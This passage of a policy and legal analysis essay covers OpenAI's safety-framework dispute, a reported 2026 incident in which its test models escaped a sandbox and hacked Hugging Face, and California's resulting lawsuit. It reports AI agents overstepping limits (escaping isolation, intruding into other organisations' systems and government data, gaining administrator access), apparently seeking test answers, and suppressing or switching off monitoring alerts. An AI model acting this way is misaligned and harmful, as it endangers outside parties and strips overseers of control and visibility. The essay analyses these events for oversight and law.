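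OpenAI's version of the rule makes some sense. A model that needs new instructions every few minutes has little opportunity to carry out a plan of its own, however good it is at hacking. The people giving the instructions may also notice if it does something strange. A developer could reasonably reserve its most demanding safeguards for models that work alone.

However, this was probably not the rule OpenAI had published. According to Fortune, the framework requires the safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the exception for less autonomous models comes from the system card. OpenAI thus announced the narrower reading alongside the first model that benefited from it. By admitting that the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI also weakened its claim that the Midas Project was wrong, because an ambiguous sentence has at least two reasonable readings.

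Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy. OpenAI described it in the system card as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That description doesn't prove long-range autonomy, because a model can work for an hour on a programming task and still be unable to pursue a complicated goal for days. But OpenAI had rated the model High without "definitive evidence" that it reached the threshold. The same caution would have favored assuming the model had long-range autonomy until tests showed otherwise.

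Zoox made a similar argument when it certified a car without a brake pedal, based on its own view of the brake rule's purpose. But unlike Zoox, which was interpreting a regulator's rule, OpenAI was interpreting its own. OpenAI knew better than anyone what it had meant, but the public could rely only on what it had written. The company could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework before the release and explaining why.

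If the attorney general had brought a case, the ambiguity would have helped OpenAI most against a charge of making misleading statements, since a company can hold a reasonable but mistaken view of an unclear text. It would have helped less against a charge of failing to comply, for which SB 53 has no good-faith defense. On that charge, a court would have had to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but no court has decided whether the same rule applies to a safety framework.

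The Midas Project's later article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, presents the dispute as part of a pattern in which commitments "give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. It classifies OpenAI's case as evading the rules. But because the group looks for violations, its list is weak evidence of how often companies delay a model to keep a promise.

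### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that it had detected and contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models.

Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. It had deliberately switched off some of the filters that normally block hacking and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the models. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently because they expected to find the test answers there. OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face made the breach public.

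The state says about 700 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) took part in the attack, which lasted around two and a half days. They gained access to a limited set of internal data and some credentials. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, adds that an OpenAI agent compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

Branch criticizes OpenAI for choosing to run the test without the safeguards that would have contained the models. This is partly unfair, because OpenAI had a good reason to switch the filters off. A test with the filters on shows what an ordinary user can get from a model, but not what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its filters. The better criticism is that the sandbox then had to make up for the missing filters, and nobody at OpenAI noticed when it failed.

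### Whether the models had crossed a red line

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought the company might already have crossed its own red lines. The attack raised the question of whether the models belonged at Critical, the level above High in the Preparedness Framework.

The attack is better evidence of dangerous ability than a test score, because the models broke into a real company that was trying to keep intruders out. But it was one successful attack, and the number of failed attempts matters too. Success against Hugging Face does not show how the models would do against a bank or a power company. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, though, so the incident may not show the most they could do with a person directing them.

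A developer that rates models by their abilities faces a circular problem. It tests a model's hacking ability to decide which safeguards the model needs, but a model that is good enough at hacking needs those safeguards during the test. The developer therefore has to estimate the result beforehand, perhaps from how earlier models performed, and secure the test accordingly.

The experts also asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment. In February, OpenAI had said that its framework did not require these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The July attack does not prove that OpenAI was wrong then, because it involved later models, including a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. But OpenAI could hardly say that the newer models lacked long-range autonomy after they had kept up an attack for more than two days without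 human direction.

### Why the attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rule

State officials said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, a developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident, usually within 15 days:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury
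- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers an injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth requires no injury. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing the models' hacking, so the exclusion might not have applied. The state would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, as well as escaping from it, and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

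OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger rules to prevent models from getting around a developer's own security controls. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, so the new duties would have affected its competitors too.

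Constantin also cites a report in Politico that the attack fell outside the law's enforcement rules. This is clearly true of the duty to report, but less certain for the duty to follow a framework, because a developer can break that duty without causing any harm. If the Preparedness Framework required safeguards for these models inside the company, and OpenAI had not implemented them, the state could seek a penalty whether or not the attack was reportable. OpenAI might respond that testing a model does not count as using it internally.

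Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom for the gap. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

### California's lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims.

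The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped.

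This makes OpenAI's description of its controls part of the case against it. If a company tells the public that its tests are safe because they are isolated and supervised, a court can check that claim.

The second claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. In the state's view, the risk that unsafe tests pose to companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users outweighs their value to society. OpenAI could reply that society benefits when a developer learns how well its models can hack before criminals do. That would be a good defense of testing in general, but the state is objecting to testing without adequate safeguards, so the relevant comparison is with the same tests in a more secure environment. OpenAI would have to show that the extra security would have made the tests much less useful or delayed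 them too long.

The state brought neither claim under SB 53, and press accounts of the complaint do not mention that law. A breach of SB 53 might in principle support the first claim, since the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices. But the state does not need to rely on SB 53, because its duties add to those under other laws. A developer that has complied with it can still be liable for a nuisance or for misleading the public.

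### What the 80 incidents show

California says OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents got out of its control more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks; some may have been trivial.

A few of the incidents were serious, if the state's allegations are correct. It alleges that in June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data from Australian government websites. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes one of the targets as a portal for health statistics. The state also says that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

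The state argues in its complaint that these incidents made the July attack "entirely foreseeable". The strength of this argument depends on when OpenAI learned of the incidents. If it knew by early July that models had repeatedly escaped, it had a clear warning. If it discovered most of the 80 incidents afterwards, while reviewing old records, they show that its monitoring was poor but not that it ignored a known danger. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state alleges OpenAI did have this warning and kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them.

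The figure also comes without the total number of tests. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in 1,000 tests, but would suggest that the sandbox nearly always worked if there were 10 million. Even a low rate would not make OpenAI's position safe. If each test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 independent tests would be about 63%.

The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. Its complaint describes OpenAI's responses to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, in a passage that The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes from CyberScoop. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It told Myrow that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as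 severe as the one at Hugging Face.

### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

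The state is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every person OpenAI misled. By comparison, a single violation of SB 53 could carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

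The order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents. A court order would also make some of OpenAI's voluntary measures enforceable. Ho added that the exchange of evidence before a trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public may learn much less if the parties settle early.

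OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have identified. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Being singled out is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak defense of the testing, like Ford's claim that Nissan's airbag inflators were worse. If every major developer has identified the problem, OpenAI will also find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, unless the others identified the problem only after the attack.

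Myrow reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation of the whole industry, and that 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack.

### Isolation as the main control

OpenAI's sandbox was the strictest kind of deployment control, since it was supposed to prevent all contact between the models and outsiders. Many safety rules are more lenient toward activity that stays inside a laboratory or company because outsiders are not exposed to it, but that reasoning applies only while the isolation works. Hugging Face was not a customer of the test and had not agreed to any risk, so limiting how many people could use the models made no difference to it.

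The sandbox was an especially weak substitute for the filters because it was made of software and settings, and a model that is good at hacking is good at finding weaknesses in those. The more dangerous the model turned out to be, the less OpenAI could rely on the sandbox to contain it. A model can also look for a way out, and hundreds of agents that share what they find can search much more thoroughly than one.

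Critics of the 737 MAX 7 wanted Boeing to assume that pilot error had already occurred. A developer could likewise assume that isolation has already failed and ask what would stop the model next. In July the filters were off and OpenAI did not notice the escape. Hugging Face's own security team contained the attack, but OpenAI could not count on every potential victim to respond as effectively.

OpenAI has since promised "more isolated" test environments, more robust controls on agents and more resources for intervening quickly when a model misbehaves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Constantin reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its safety rules. Faster intervention is the more direct answer to what went wrong in July because it limits the damage after an escape, while better isolation makes an escape less likely.

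However, monitoring can fail for the same reason as a sandbox. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A monitor that runs on systems the agents cannot reach would be harder to disable, but OpenAI would have to retest it with each more capable model.
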